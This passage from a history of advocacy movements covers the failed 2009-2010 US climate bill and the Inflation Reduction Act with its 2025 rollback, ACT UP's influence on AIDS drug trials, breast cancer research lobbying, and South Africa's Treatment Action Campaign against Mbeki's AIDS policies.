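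The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups formed the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) with large companies, and the companies were supposed to bring Republican votes. Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to negotiate the details of its policy proposals. On June 26, 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a climate bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, who had introduced the House nuclear freeze resolution in 1982. The bill would have failed without the votes of eight Republicans.

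During the summer recess, Tea Party activists, conservatives who had begun protesting against Obama that February, shouted down Democrats at town hall meetings. Opponents also ran advertisements saying that "cap and tax" would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the average would be about $175 in 2020, but only 24 percent of people in a May 2009 poll said they understood the term "cap and trade", so few could judge the claim. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, dropped the legislation without a vote.

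In a study commissioned by the Rockefeller Family Fund, Skocpol blames the environmental groups' strategy. Companies in USCAP could bargain for a favorable bill while paying trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such fallback, so they needed a deal more than the companies did and kept conceding free permits to polluters. In their advertising, the groups' allies asked the public to support action in general but said little about what the bill would do for a family.

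She contrasts this with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that campaigned for Obama's health law. Each steering member had to assign two staff and contribute about $500,000 in money or other resources. The coalition raised $47 million over two years and aimed to organize in the districts of nearly all Democrats in Congress, not only the wavering ones. Climate campaigners spent far more, with Gore's group spending $80 million to $100 million a year and another campaign spending about $50 million on advertising. When a special election cost the Democrats their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, the health coalition could press legislators to finish, but the climate campaign had no comparable organization.

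Skocpol's account of why the climate campaign was weak is persuasive, but comparing the climate bill with the health law cannot show that local organizing would have saved the climate bill. Democrats finished the health law with a Senate procedure that needs only 51 votes. Skocpol reports in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation. Many came from states that mined coal or burned a lot of it. A local network would have needed to change their minds, which is much harder than keeping the support of a sympathetic member.

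Eric Pooley, an EDF vice-president who had written a book on the campaign, accused Skocpol of "hindsight bias", saying that nobody had foreseen the Tea Party, Climate Central reported. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he argued that the campaigners had always known USCAP would not be enough, and that groups with strong local networks had stayed out because the bill did not excite them. That reply supports Skocpol more than EDF, since USCAP's concessions were largely why the bill was unexciting. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, gave opponents 60 percent of the blame and the media 30 percent, and insisted that 51 senators would have voted yes.

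Others accepted Skocpol's diagnosis but not her remedy. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) argued that the campaign failed because it tried to hide that energy prices would rise. Skocpol's own proposal was close to this, a carbon tax that would return 75 to 80 percent of the revenue in highly visible annual checks. Bill McKibben, the founder of the climate group 350.org, welcomed the call for grassroots work but warned in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that half measures help less with climate than with health care, because delay makes the climate problem worse.

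### The Sunrise Movement and the unions

Young activists founded the Sunrise Movement in 2017 to do some of what Skocpol had asked for. It organized local "hubs" and campaigned in Democratic primaries, where a few thousand volunteers could matter. In November 2018 its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, and the newly elected Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined them. They held a second occupation on December 10, pictured in MPR News' *What a botched climate bill can teach us about passing reform today* (2019). Sunrise demanded a "Green New Deal" of public investment and guaranteed jobs, which Ocasio-Cortez and Markey introduced as a resolution in February 2019.

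The resolution promised jobs, but unions had not agreed to it. The energy committee of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, wrote to the sponsors that it would not accept proposals that threatened its members' livelihoods. Construction unions in particular had members with good jobs building pipelines and gas plants, and doubted that solar companies would pay as well. The BlueGreen Alliance, which the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club had founded in 2006, had worked on this problem for years, mostly by asking for wage standards and American-made materials.

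Sunrise had more success with the Democratic Party. Varshini Prakash, one of its founders, joined a task force that Biden and Bernie Sanders set up in 2020 after their primary contest. That July, Biden proposed spending $2 trillion on clean energy over four years. Heninger would call this the wrong kind of success because it tied climate policy more closely to one party. By then, few Republicans in Congress could be recruited.

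The result was the Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed in August 2022. It provided about $369 billion for energy and climate. Apart from a fee on leaked methane, it subsidized clean energy instead of charging for pollution. Its tax credits reflected the unions' demands. A company building a $100 million solar farm could claim a credit of $6 million, or $30 million if it paid prevailing wages and hired apprentices. Projects could earn further bonuses for using American materials and for being located in coal, oil and gas regions.

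The Senate passed the act by 51 votes to 50, using the procedure that Democrats had ruled out for climate in 2009. Joe Manchin of West Virginia had the deciding vote, and Sunrise had little influence over him. The United Mine Workers had more, and publicly asked him to reconsider after he rejected an earlier version in December 2021. The union wanted the incentives for factories in the coalfields and the money for miners with black lung disease. Nobody can say how much its appeal mattered to Manchin, who also won new oil and gas leasing. Sunrise deserves more credit for making climate a priority that Democratic leaders returned to after each failure.

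### How much of the 2022 law survived

Democrats hoped that local jobs would protect the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy tax credits. Most of the announced factory investment went to districts with Republican representatives. In August 2024 eighteen House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson opposing full repeal, and twenty-one signed a similar letter in March 2025. That July Trump signed a tax and spending law that ended or shortened many of the credits, a change expected to save roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years. Only two House Republicans voted against it, so nearly all the signers still in the House voted to cut the credits.

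| Credit in the 2022 law | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Buying electric vehicles | Ended it on September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels and heat pumps | Ended it on December 31, 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Required construction to start by July 4, 2026, or the project to be running by the end of 2027 |
| Battery storage, new nuclear and geothermal plants | Kept the full credit for projects started by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
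| Making batteries and solar parts | Kept most of it, but ended support for wind parts after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Kept it |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended it to 2029 |

The law also took back unspent grants and postponed the methane fee until 2034.

Local benefits softened the repeal. The House had wanted to give wind and solar developers only sixty days to start building. Senators including Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Iowa's two Republicans, whose state gets more than half its electricity from wind, won them a year. The credits that survived best mostly went to established industries with Republican support, such as nuclear power, ethanol and oil companies interested in carbon capture. Battery factories kept their subsidy, but the repeal ended the credit for buying electric cars, which had supported demand for batteries.

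So jobs in a district led to concessions, but not to a vote against the party. Timing probably contributed, as many of the factories had not opened by 2025 and the promised jobs had no workers to defend them. The form of the benefits mattered too. The 2010 health law gave insurance directly to millions of people, and in 2017, when Republicans controlled the whole government, the Senate failed by one vote to repeal parts of it because McCain and two other Republicans voted no. The climate law paid mainly companies, and its most visible benefits to households, the credits for cars and home solar panels, were among the first to end.

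## AIDS activists and medical researchers in the United States

AIDS activists in the United States started with a community and had to learn the science, whereas the physicists, biologists and climate scientists who went into politics already had expertise and needed supporters. Love Canal's residents had collected health data with a biologist's help, but AIDS activists learned enough to argue with leading researchers about how to test a drug, and won several of the arguments.

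Doctors first recognized AIDS in 1981. HIV, the virus that causes it, gradually destroys the immune system's helper T cells until the patient catches infections that a healthy body would fight off. Many of those who caught the virus in the 1980s were in their twenties and thirties. Because most people stay outwardly well for years after infection, they had time to organize as well as an urgent reason to do so.

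### The Denver Principles and the treatment underground

In June 1983 about a dozen gay men with AIDS met for the first time at a lesbian and gay health conference in Denver. In their statement, reproduced in HIV Caucus' *The Denver Principles*, they condemned attempts to call them "victims" and also objected to "patients" because it implied "dependence upon the care of others". They listed their rights, including the right to full explanations of medical procedures and, according to NAPWA's *The Denver Principles*, the right to refuse to take part in research without jeopardizing their treatment. An admirer quoted in Windy City Times (2011) credits the document with changing relations between doctors and patients for every disease.

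AIDS activists in the United States drew on two older movements, gay activism and the women's health movement. *Impure Science* (Epstein 1996) describes how gay activists had already persuaded psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness. Feminists had set up their own clinics in the 1970s and taught women the medicine that doctors kept to themselves, and many of the women who joined AIDS groups had learned from them to question medical claims. Gay neighborhoods also had newspapers, fundraisers and many doctors. People with hemophilia, thousands of whom had caught HIV from blood products, had far more trouble organizing. The condition affects about one person in ten thousand, so most of them had never met anyone else who had it.

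People with AIDS first used these networks to get drugs. By 1985 couriers were bringing ribavirin, an unproven antiviral, from Mexican pharmacies, where it cost two dollars a box. "Buyers clubs" in American cities later sold a range of unapproved treatments. Some patients also found ways to identify their pills in the trial of AZT, the first approved drug against HIV. Some participants received a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors were supposed to know who got which. Patients in Miami opened the capsules and found that AZT tasted bitter and the placebo sweet. The manufacturer then made the placebo bitter too, and patients began taking their pills to chemists for analysis.

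Others ran their own trials. In May 1987 a group of activists asked Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's main AIDS research program, to recommend inhaled pentamidine to prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Fauci refused because nobody had shown that it worked. Community doctors and patients in New York, and a network of doctors in San Francisco, tested the drug through ordinary medical practices while the government was still preparing its trial. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use based on their data, the first time it had relied on community research alone.

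### How ACT UP combined protest with proposals

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, began in New York in March 1987 and soon had chapters in other cities. Its first big target was the FDA, because new drugs typically took six to eight years to reach the market. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. Many lay on the ground with mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Police arrested about two hundred people.

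Before the protest, members had written a 35-page handbook on how the FDA worked and what was wrong with it, and the group's media committee had reduced it to a few demands that reporters could repeat. Two weeks after the protest, a smaller group met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP, told Epstein that they chose about five issues for the meeting instead of reading out forty demands. The atomic scientists and the freeze campaign had both struggled to turn public attention into specific proposals, but ACT UP had its proposals ready before the protest drew press coverage.

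The experts inside ACT UP were mostly amateurs. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught many of them. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter for a film company, spent a night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members. But the members were not typical patients. In a survey of 413 members of the New York chapter, 78 percent were white, 80 percent were men and 35 percent had some postgraduate education. Gay men without those advantages, and most women with HIV, would have found it much harder to teach themselves virology.

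The campaign against the FDA also gained unlikely allies in the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal*, which wanted less regulation of drug companies and supported faster access to drugs. Henry Waxman, a liberal congressman who was normally a friend of gay voters, worried about weakening the rules that protected patients. Barr said that the activists were concerned about helping the deregulators, but not enough to stop.

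### What changed in the trials

Researchers had long assumed that patients would join a trial only if they could not get the drug elsewhere. Martin Delaney, the founder of the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, argued in 1988 that restricting access for this reason was ruining the trials, because desperate people lied to get in and shared their pills. For example, a drug might cut the number of people who fall ill during a trial from 20 in every 100 to 10. If half the placebo group secretly takes the drug, 15 in every 100 of that group fall ill instead of 20. The measured benefit is then halved, and researchers may conclude that a useful drug does nothing.

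Jim Eigo and others in ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee proposed a "parallel track" that would supply promising drugs, after early safety tests, to people who could not join a trial. Fauci endorsed it in June 1989, saying that researchers did not need "to hold a gun to their heads" to recruit patients.

That month, activists took over the opening ceremony of the international AIDS conference in Montreal and handed out a national research agenda. Peter Staley, an ACT UP member, wrote in POZ on the conference's twenty-fifth anniversary that the document "wowed the researchers in attendance". Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, had a more mixed reaction. She was almost afraid to approach the men giving it out, and she wrote many dismayed notes in its margins about what they had misunderstood. She also found many sensible points and invited activists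 to join her statisticians' working group.

Their most successful argument there was about who could join trials. Investigators wanted "clean data" from similar patients with no complicating drugs or conditions. At one New York site they screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, who was going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of one treatment because he had already tried another. David Byar, a government statistician who died of AIDS in 1991, explained that such strictness was mostly unnecessary. If researchers assign patients to treatments at random, those taking other medicines should be spread fairly evenly between the groups. Doctors can also learn from a varied group how a drug works in the people who will take it.

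In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles, one by Byar and other statisticians, that endorsed broader entry rules and a role for patients in planning trials. Cancer researchers already worked this way, and Rebecca Smith of ACT UP acknowledged that statisticians had been saying much of it for years. The activists had joined a dispute among scientists, and some of the best-qualified scientists agreed with them. The activists contributed anger, publicity and the cooperation of patients, which every investigator needed.

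Activists also wanted places on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government network that chose which drugs to test. Many investigators objected. In May 1990, a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and police arrested 82. Fauci later opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives seats on the committees, including the executive committee. Activists had kept up relations with him throughout, and Staley had suggested dinner with Fauci before the demonstration to warn him about it.

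### Did faster approval help patients?

A trial that measures survival has to wait until enough participants fall ill or die. Activists asked the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. They proposed the count of CD4 cells, the helper T cells that HIV destroys. Delaney thought it was wrong to wait for full proof while people were dying.

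Ellenberg pointed out that although people with low CD4 counts die sooner, this does not prove that a drug which raises the count will delay death. For example, if 10 percent of people with 300 cells develop AIDS within two years, against 20 percent of people with 200, a drug that lifts someone from 200 to 300 halves the risk only if the extra cells work normally and last, and the drug does no other damage. Heart specialists had recently seen a similar problem when drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats tripled the risk of sudden death.

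In July 1991 an FDA advisory committee voted five to two in favor of ddI, largely because CD4 counts had risen modestly in patients taking it and fallen in those who stayed on AZT. The following spring, a completed trial showed that ddI helped patients. The committee then considered another drug, ddC, for use with AZT. The main evidence was a study of 56 patients, with no comparison group, in which CD4 counts rose by about 120 cells at the higher doses. As many as ten thousand Americans were already taking bootleg ddC. By then the FDA had adopted a formal policy, accelerated approval, which let it license a drug on a surrogate marker if the company did further trials to confirm the benefit. The committee voted eight to three in favor, and the FDA approved the combination in June 1992.

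A year later, at a conference in Berlin, Margaret Fischl of the University of Miami presented the longer trial. Of the patients on AZT alone, 42 percent had become seriously ill or died, compared with 43 percent on ddC alone and 39 percent on both, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fischl emphasized a benefit among patients who had started with higher CD4 counts. Barr, who had once pressed for these drugs, shouted at her that she had staked her career on them and "I have staked my life." Concorde, a European trial, had already reported that starting AZT before symptoms appeared raised CD4 counts without improving survival. After three years, 92 percent of the patients who started early were alive, compared with 93 percent of those who waited.

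Some New York activists then became the strictest critics of the evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP two years earlier, argued that accelerated approval encouraged companies to produce more mediocre drugs similar to AZT and neglect the follow-up studies. Its members wanted trials of up to 5,000 patients for the next class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, with separate access for people who could not wait. One member complained that patients had to "take the drug company's word for it". Project Inform, which answered calls from people who wanted the drugs, organized a defense of accelerated approval. Brenda Lein, who worked there, thought the New Yorkers had lost touch with such people, although many of the New Yorkers had HIV themselves.

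Later evidence favored each side on different drugs. A larger trial, Delta, showed in 1995 that adding ddC to AZT prolonged life for people who had never taken AZT, as Fischl's patients had. But ddC became the least used drug of its class, and its manufacturer stopped selling it in 2006. The protease inhibitors were much stronger, and researchers could now measure the amount of virus in the blood, which proved a better marker than CD4 counts. The FDA approved one of them, indinavir, in 42 days in 1996, and a trial the next year showed that adding it to two older drugs roughly halved the rate of AIDS and death. Many people would have died if approval had waited for a three-year survival trial. The New Yorkers had particularly objected to the thin evidence on saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor to win accelerated approval, and its maker had to reformulate it because the body absorbed so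 little of it.

The FDA still uses accelerated approval, now mainly for cancer drugs. The Treatment Action Group's complaint that companies are slow to confirm that their drugs work has also persisted. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it approves a drug this way.

### Trial 076 and the argument over who spoke for patients

The activists who dealt with Fauci could say what gay men in New York and San Francisco wanted from a trial, but they were less able to speak for others. Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of American adults with AIDS but only 20 percent of participants in the government's trials, according to figures published in 1989. Until 1986 researchers routinely excluded women who might become pregnant. The official definition of AIDS also omitted illnesses that only women got, which kept some women from being diagnosed and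 claiming the benefits that required a diagnosis.

Members of ACT UP's Women's Caucus campaigned for years to change that definition. To get a first meeting with the head of the government's trials, they had to stage a sit-in at his office, while men from the Treatment and Data Committee were meeting his colleagues regularly. In 1993 the government added invasive cervical cancer and other conditions to the definition.

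The sharpest quarrel was over a trial known as 076, which tested whether giving AZT to pregnant women could protect their babies from HIV. Members of the Women's Caucus, most of them white, called it unethical and bad science. They argued that, after years of excluding women, researchers were now studying them for the sake of their fetuses. Several Black women who helped run the trial denounced the protesters, some Black and Latino community representatives called ACT UP racist, and the meeting ended in chaos.

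The trial's results, announced in 1994, were among the best news of the epidemic. More than a quarter of the babies in the placebo group had HIV, compared with 8 percent in the AZT group. The treatment prevented about 17 infections per hundred births, while the other 83 babies were exposed to a toxic drug without benefit. The infections prevented were well worth that exposure, and stopping the trial would have been a terrible mistake. The protesters' concern about the women was still reasonable, since the result immediately led to arguments over whether to force all pregnant women to be tested for HIV.

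Members also disagreed about how much effort to put into drugs. A new pill was of little use to someone who had no doctor or no home. Moisés Agosto, a Puerto Rican activist in New York, found that many people in communities of color saw treatment activism as "an upper-middle class, white gay-boy thing to do", and he translated treatment information into Spanish to change their minds. Members of the New York chapter's housing committee founded Housing Works, which is still running, in 1990 to find homes for people with AIDS. The San Francisco chapter split the same year. Most of those who left were white gay men with HIV who wanted to concentrate on drugs, while many of the women and people of color wanted to confront racism and inequality in health care too.

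### The departure of the Treatment Action Group

In New York, the argument came to a head when members of a women's committee proposed that nobody in ACT UP meet government officials face to face for six months. Harrington was baffled, since ACT UP had spent years demanding a say in government decisions. But the men had been meeting with officials without the women. Risa Dennenberg wrote that at the end of a tense government conference on women and HIV in December 1990, she and two colleagues were in the hotel lobby when they ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee who were on their way to a social event with the same officials.

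In January 1992 about a dozen members of the committee left to form the Treatment Action Group. Harrington (2002), in *A Peek Back at TAG's First Year*, explains that infighting was getting in the way of research and that many members were falling ill or dying, and Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 30* gives much the same reasons. A left-wing article, Marxists Internet Archive's *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, describes the founders as "wealthy and influential" people who had formed an invitation-only group. Membership was indeed by invitation, unlike ACT UP's. But the founders kept protesting, and five days after the split, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG at Ten*, eight of them chained themselves to trucks at a drug company in Massachusetts over the price of a treatment for an eye infection.

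Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves, whose group was small enough to meet in a living room, then spent months reading the NIH's AIDS research grants. Eighteen institutes ran their own programs, and nobody had the authority to plan the research as a whole. Harrington and Gonsalves proposed a stronger central office in their report, which Senator Edward Kennedy used as the basis for an amendment that became law in 1993. Harrington notes that the NIH's AIDS budget tripled to $2.4 billion over the group's first decade, though Congress was increasing funding for medical research generally in those years.

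Epstein treats the split as a downside of the activists' success. People who learn a science well enough to influence it become more like scientists and have less in common with the members who did not learn it. One of his sources distinguishes "lay expert" activists from "lay lay" ones. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later worked with the Treatment Action Group, told him that members asked for less as they learned what was not possible.

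The novelist Sarah Schulman, who belonged to ACT UP New York, objects to accounts in which a few white men who mastered the science save everybody else. Her *Let the Record Show* (2021), which draws on nearly two hundred interviews with surviving members, gives much of the credit to women and people of color, some of whom brought long experience of civil disobedience from earlier movements. In her view, ACT UP was powerful because many small groups could pursue different campaigns at once without agreeing on one strategy. She attributes the split to unequal access, since officials found it easier to deal with men who resembled them.

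Schulman is right that a history of drug trials will leave out activists' work on housing, needle exchange and the definition of AIDS, much of which her interviews recover. Epstein reports her belief that treatment activism stopped being effective when direct action declined. Her critics in the Treatment Action Group can fairly answer that the 1993 law came after the split and owed more to a well-researched report than to a march. It is unclear whether officials would have read the report so carefully if they had not remembered the marches. Harrington told Epstein that a large demonstration would have been "stupid" when a couple of phone calls got the same result, but officials took those calls partly because ACT UP had once protested on their lawns in large numbers.

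### Breast cancer advocates and the defense budget

After seeing AIDS activists win research money, women with breast cancer began lobbying for it too. Several patient groups founded the National Breast Cancer Coalition in 1991. That fall the coalition aimed to collect 175,000 letters to Congress and the president, roughly one for each woman expected to be diagnosed that year, and delivered about 600,000. It then asked scientists how much more money researchers could use well, and they said another $300 million.

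Federal budget rules then made it very hard to move money from defense to domestic programs. Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, got around them by putting $210 million for breast cancer research into the Army's 1993 budget. Federal spending on the disease rose from about $90 million to more than $400 million in two years. The coalition also won a place for patients on the panels that judge the Army program's grant applications, and in 1995 it began teaching advocates the biology and statistics they needed to serve on them.

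The coalition's members did this without occupying any offices, but they had advantages that AIDS activists lacked. Breast cancer affected voters in every congressional district, and politicians risked nothing by sympathizing with them. The coalition also asked for money, which Congress could provide by a vote. A cure was harder to get. In 2010 the coalition set a deadline of January 1, 2020, for learning how to end breast cancer. About 42,000 American women died of the disease in 2020.

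## The Treatment Action Campaign in South Africa

By 1996, the drugs that American AIDS activists had fought for were keeping people alive. When the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) started in South Africa in 1998, a year of treatment there cost about 100,000 rand (more than $15,000) per patient, and public clinics did not provide it. Around 2000, according to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, one in five pregnant women had HIV, and AIDS was the country's leading cause of death.

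TAC's founders expected to fight drug companies over prices with the government on their side. Most of them had taken part in the struggle against apartheid, as had the African National Congress (ANC), which had governed since the first democratic election in 1994. But Thabo Mbeki, who became president in 1999, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government turned out to be the larger obstacle.

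### Treatment literacy

On December 10, 1998, between ten and fifteen people handed out leaflets on the steps of St George's Cathedral in Cape Town. *Transnational networks of influence in South African AIDS treatment activism* (Grebe, 2008) reports that many passers-by had not known that AIDS was treatable. The campaign's founders included Zackie Achmat, a gay rights campaigner with HIV, and Mark Heywood of the AIDS Law Project, a legal group at a Johannesburg university. Sipho Mthathi, who later ran the campaign, says in the University of Cape Town's *Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) Strategies* that it "didn't begin as a grassroots movement" but with a few middle-class people.

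The founders knew how to organize and use the courts, but they knew little medicine. Heywood (2015), in *The Treatment Action Campaign's Quest for Equality in HIV and Health*, recalls inviting members of ACT UP in New York to teach them. TAC then developed its own program, called treatment literacy. It trained activists and trainers in how HIV attacks the immune system and how the drugs work, and published plainly written manuals on both. At one point several hundred people received a monthly stipend to teach.

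The training was medically useful as well as political. HIV becomes resistant when patients skip doses, so people with little schooling had to understand why they must take several drugs every day for life. *Situating Expertise* describes how lay workers in Lusikisiki, a poor rural district, prepared patients for treatment and ran support groups. TAC's practitioners checked whether clinics there had medicines in stock. Unlike ACT UP's lay experts, TAC's members were mostly poor Black women, many of them unemployed.

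TAC also had to persuade people to talk about the disease. Heywood estimates that in 1998 fewer than ten of the two million South Africans with HIV were open about it. Members began wearing "HIV positive" T-shirts whether or not they had the virus, so that nobody could tell who did and those without it learned how strangers treated people with it. At its peak in 2003 and 2004, TAC had more than 35,000 members in hundreds of branches. It was far better at organizing than most expert movements, although Achmat and Heywood still supplied most of the strategy.

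### The drug companies' lawsuit

In 1997 Nelson Mandela's government passed a law that would let it obtain patented medicines more cheaply. About forty drug companies sued to block it, and the United States put South Africa on a trade watch list. American AIDS activists, including ACT UP members, responded by targeting Al Gore's presidential campaign, because he headed the American side of a trade commission that was pressing South Africa to drop the law.

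TAC asked to join the case on the government's side as a friend of the court. It brought in the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), a federation with well over a million members, whose campaigns organizer signed the main affidavit. The night before the hearing, the two organizations held a vigil in a tent outside the court, and TAC's leaders explained the legal issues to senior union officials until two in the morning. The next day 5,000 people marched.

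In April 2001, after the judge had admitted TAC's evidence, the companies dropped their lawsuit. Some commentators credit activist pressure and others the companies' bad publicity, but the activists had created much of that publicity. Competition also mattered, because in February the Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, which made the companies' prices very hard to defend.

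TAC and its union allies next complained to South Africa's competition authority that GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim were abusing their patents. On its fifth birthday, the Treatment Action Campaign (2003) announced a settlement under which the two companies would allow other manufacturers to make cheaper versions of their AIDS drugs.

### Mbeki and the nevirapine ruling

Mbeki's doubts about AIDS began when the promoters of an unproven remedy gave him a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training. The magistrate had drawn on the arguments of Americans who denied that HIV caused AIDS. Mbeki went on to question HIV tests and the safety of AIDS drugs, and in 2000 he invited roughly equal numbers of such "dissidents" and mainstream scientists to join a presidential advisory panel.

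That July, the international AIDS conference met in Durban. Days earlier, hundreds of scientists had signed a declaration stating that HIV causes AIDS, but Mbeki told the delegates that "we cannot blame everything on a single virus". Hoosen Coovadia, the pediatrician who chaired the conference, told Grebe that this attack on science had politicized him more than the moral case for treatment. Scientists who might have avoided an argument about drug prices now had a reason to help TAC. Quarraisha Abdool Karim, who had once directed the government's AIDS program, became one of its expert witnesses.

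Their evidence concerned nevirapine, a drug that roughly halves the risk that a mother will pass on HIV when she takes one dose in labor and her newborn takes another. In 1999 more than 25 of every 100 babies born to South African women with HIV caught the virus, so the two doses could protect at least 12 of them. The manufacturer had offered to supply the drug free for five years. The government said it needed to study the drug's safety and supplied it at only two public sites in each province, so doctors at other public hospitals could not give it to their patients.

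TAC sued in 2001. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care, but requires the state only to take "reasonable" measures within its available resources. On July 5, 2002, the Constitutional Court ruled that the restriction was unreasonable and ordered the government to lift it. The government lost because the medicine cost it nothing and many of the excluded hospitals already had staff who could test and counsel mothers. The court did not say every patient was entitled to any drug that might help. By 2011, with better drugs, fewer than 3 percent of babies born to mothers with HIV were infected.

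### Opposing the ANC without leaving it

Most TAC members voted for the ANC, which had won two-thirds of the vote in 1999. No opposition party had a realistic chance of replacing it, and Achmat acknowledged that TAC would lose members if it seemed to threaten leaders they had elected. In *A moral to the tale*, published in the South African Labour Bulletin, Heywood describes TAC as "neither anti-government nor anti-ANC" but willing to oppose both fiercely.

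The campaign therefore attacked the policy while keeping the ANC's traditions. Members called one another "comrade", sang anti-apartheid songs with new words, and compared their lawbreaking to the ANC's Defiance Campaign of 1952. TAC's leaders told suspicious trade unionists that suing the government meant using rights the liberation struggle had won. They also kept in touch with sympathetic ANC legislators and with the head of the government's AIDS program. ANC leaders called TAC a front for the drug companies, but the charge was hard to sustain because TAC had just helped the government defeat those companies in court.

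COSATU was in a more awkward position than TAC because it had a formal alliance with the ANC. It could fight drug companies without straining that alliance, but fighting Mbeki meant opposing its own partner. COSATU representatives had already urged caution in 2000, when Achmat was in Thailand buying a cheap copy of a patented antifungal drug. They told him not to bring it home, but he did. But when ANC politicians claimed that TAC had infiltrated the unions, the teachers' union newspaper ran the headline "No, Mr President, we cannot infiltrate ourselves".

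In 2002 TAC won support from both unions and business for a national treatment plan, but the government broke off the talks. On February 14, 2003, between 10,000 and 15,000 people marched to the opening of Parliament, and Quackdown's *Extract Two* notes that all three of the country's union federations took part. Five weeks later TAC began a civil disobedience campaign. Activists went to police stations to lay charges of culpable homicide against the health and trade ministers. They refused to leave until the police arrested the ministers, but the police arrested hundreds of activists instead.

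The trade minister, Alec Erwin, had been a union leader. COSATU publicly criticized the campaign, though some of its leaders told TAC privately that they supported it. Achmat and Heywood proposed calling the campaign a "mass protest" to spare COSATU embarrassment, but TAC's members and executive refused. Unlike the Clamshell Alliance's leaders in 1978, Achmat and Heywood had consulted their members first, and they accepted the decision. The alliance with COSATU survived because the two sides had spent four years building trust and could disagree in public.

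In August 2003 the cabinet overrode its health minister and decided to provide treatment. TAC was one of several causes. Drug prices had collapsed, the Treasury had already set aside money, and an election was due the following April. But TAC had helped to lower the prices, and the protests had made delay embarrassing for a government that would soon face voters.

### What the delay cost

The program started in 2004 and grew slowly at first. In 2008 about 370,000 of the 890,000 people who needed the drugs were getting them from the public health system, according to openDemocracy's *Treating AIDS with activism in South Africa*. By 2014 about 2.5 million people were getting them, a third of everyone in the world receiving such treatment. Average life expectancy had risen from 50 to 60 in ten years, and the standard combination of drugs cost the state less than 1,080 rand per patient a year.

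*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* gives the best-known estimate of the lives lost under Mbeki, covering 2000 to 2005. It compares the number of people who received the drugs with the number the government could reasonably have treated. It concludes that the delay led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives, or 2.2 million years of life, about 6.7 years per person. Another 35,000 babies were born with HIV, losing 1.6 million years of life, or about 46 years each. The estimate depends heavily on how many people the government could reasonably have treated. If that number were 100,000 lower than the paper assumes, the estimate of lives lost would fall by roughly the same amount.

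*Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, a later modelling study, gives a larger total for a longer period. It suggests that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that the government could have prevented 2.20 million by promptly following international guidelines. Some of the 480,000 extra deaths came after Mbeki left office in 2008, so the figure does not reflect his policies alone.

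The same model allows a rough estimate of how many deaths TAC's pressure prevented. In the model, 376,000 adults would have died of HIV-related causes in 2014 without treatment, and treatment cut that by about three-quarters, or 281,000. If the program had started a year later and grown at the same pace, it would therefore have prevented about 281,000 fewer deaths by the end of 2014. That figure is probably too high, since a later program could have used cheaper drugs and expanded faster. Even so, if TAC and its allies brought treatment forward by only three months, they may have prevented tens of thousands of deaths.

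### Donors and decline

TAC began with no money, staff or office. Within a decade it had more than a hundred employees and was spending over 50 million rand a year, about $5 million. Foreign governments gave generously, partly because TAC was leading the opposition to Mbeki's AIDS policies.

Heywood, a TAC founder, writes that donors required reports so complicated that leaders spent more time on them than on local branches. He also writes that, because so many members were unemployed, some people joined for the stipends and competed with one another for them. In 2007 a dispute among the leaders ended with Mthathi and several senior staff leaving. The next year, after an evaluation requested by a Swedish aid agency, TAC limited its work to six "model districts" and in effect cut off its other branches. Heywood, who had argued for the change, now considers it a mistake.

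By 2009 South Africa had a health minister who agreed with TAC, and donors were losing interest. A funding crisis in 2014 forced TAC to cut its budget and appeal to individuals for money. Achmat complained that the unions' wealthy investment companies could solve the problem "in a day" and that many union members owed TAC their lives. By 2015 TAC had a little over 5,000 activists and had turned to monitoring clinics and protesting against drug shortages. It easily passes the ten-year test, but the state-funded treatment program it had demanded was by then more secure than TAC itself.

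### PEPFAR and its coalition

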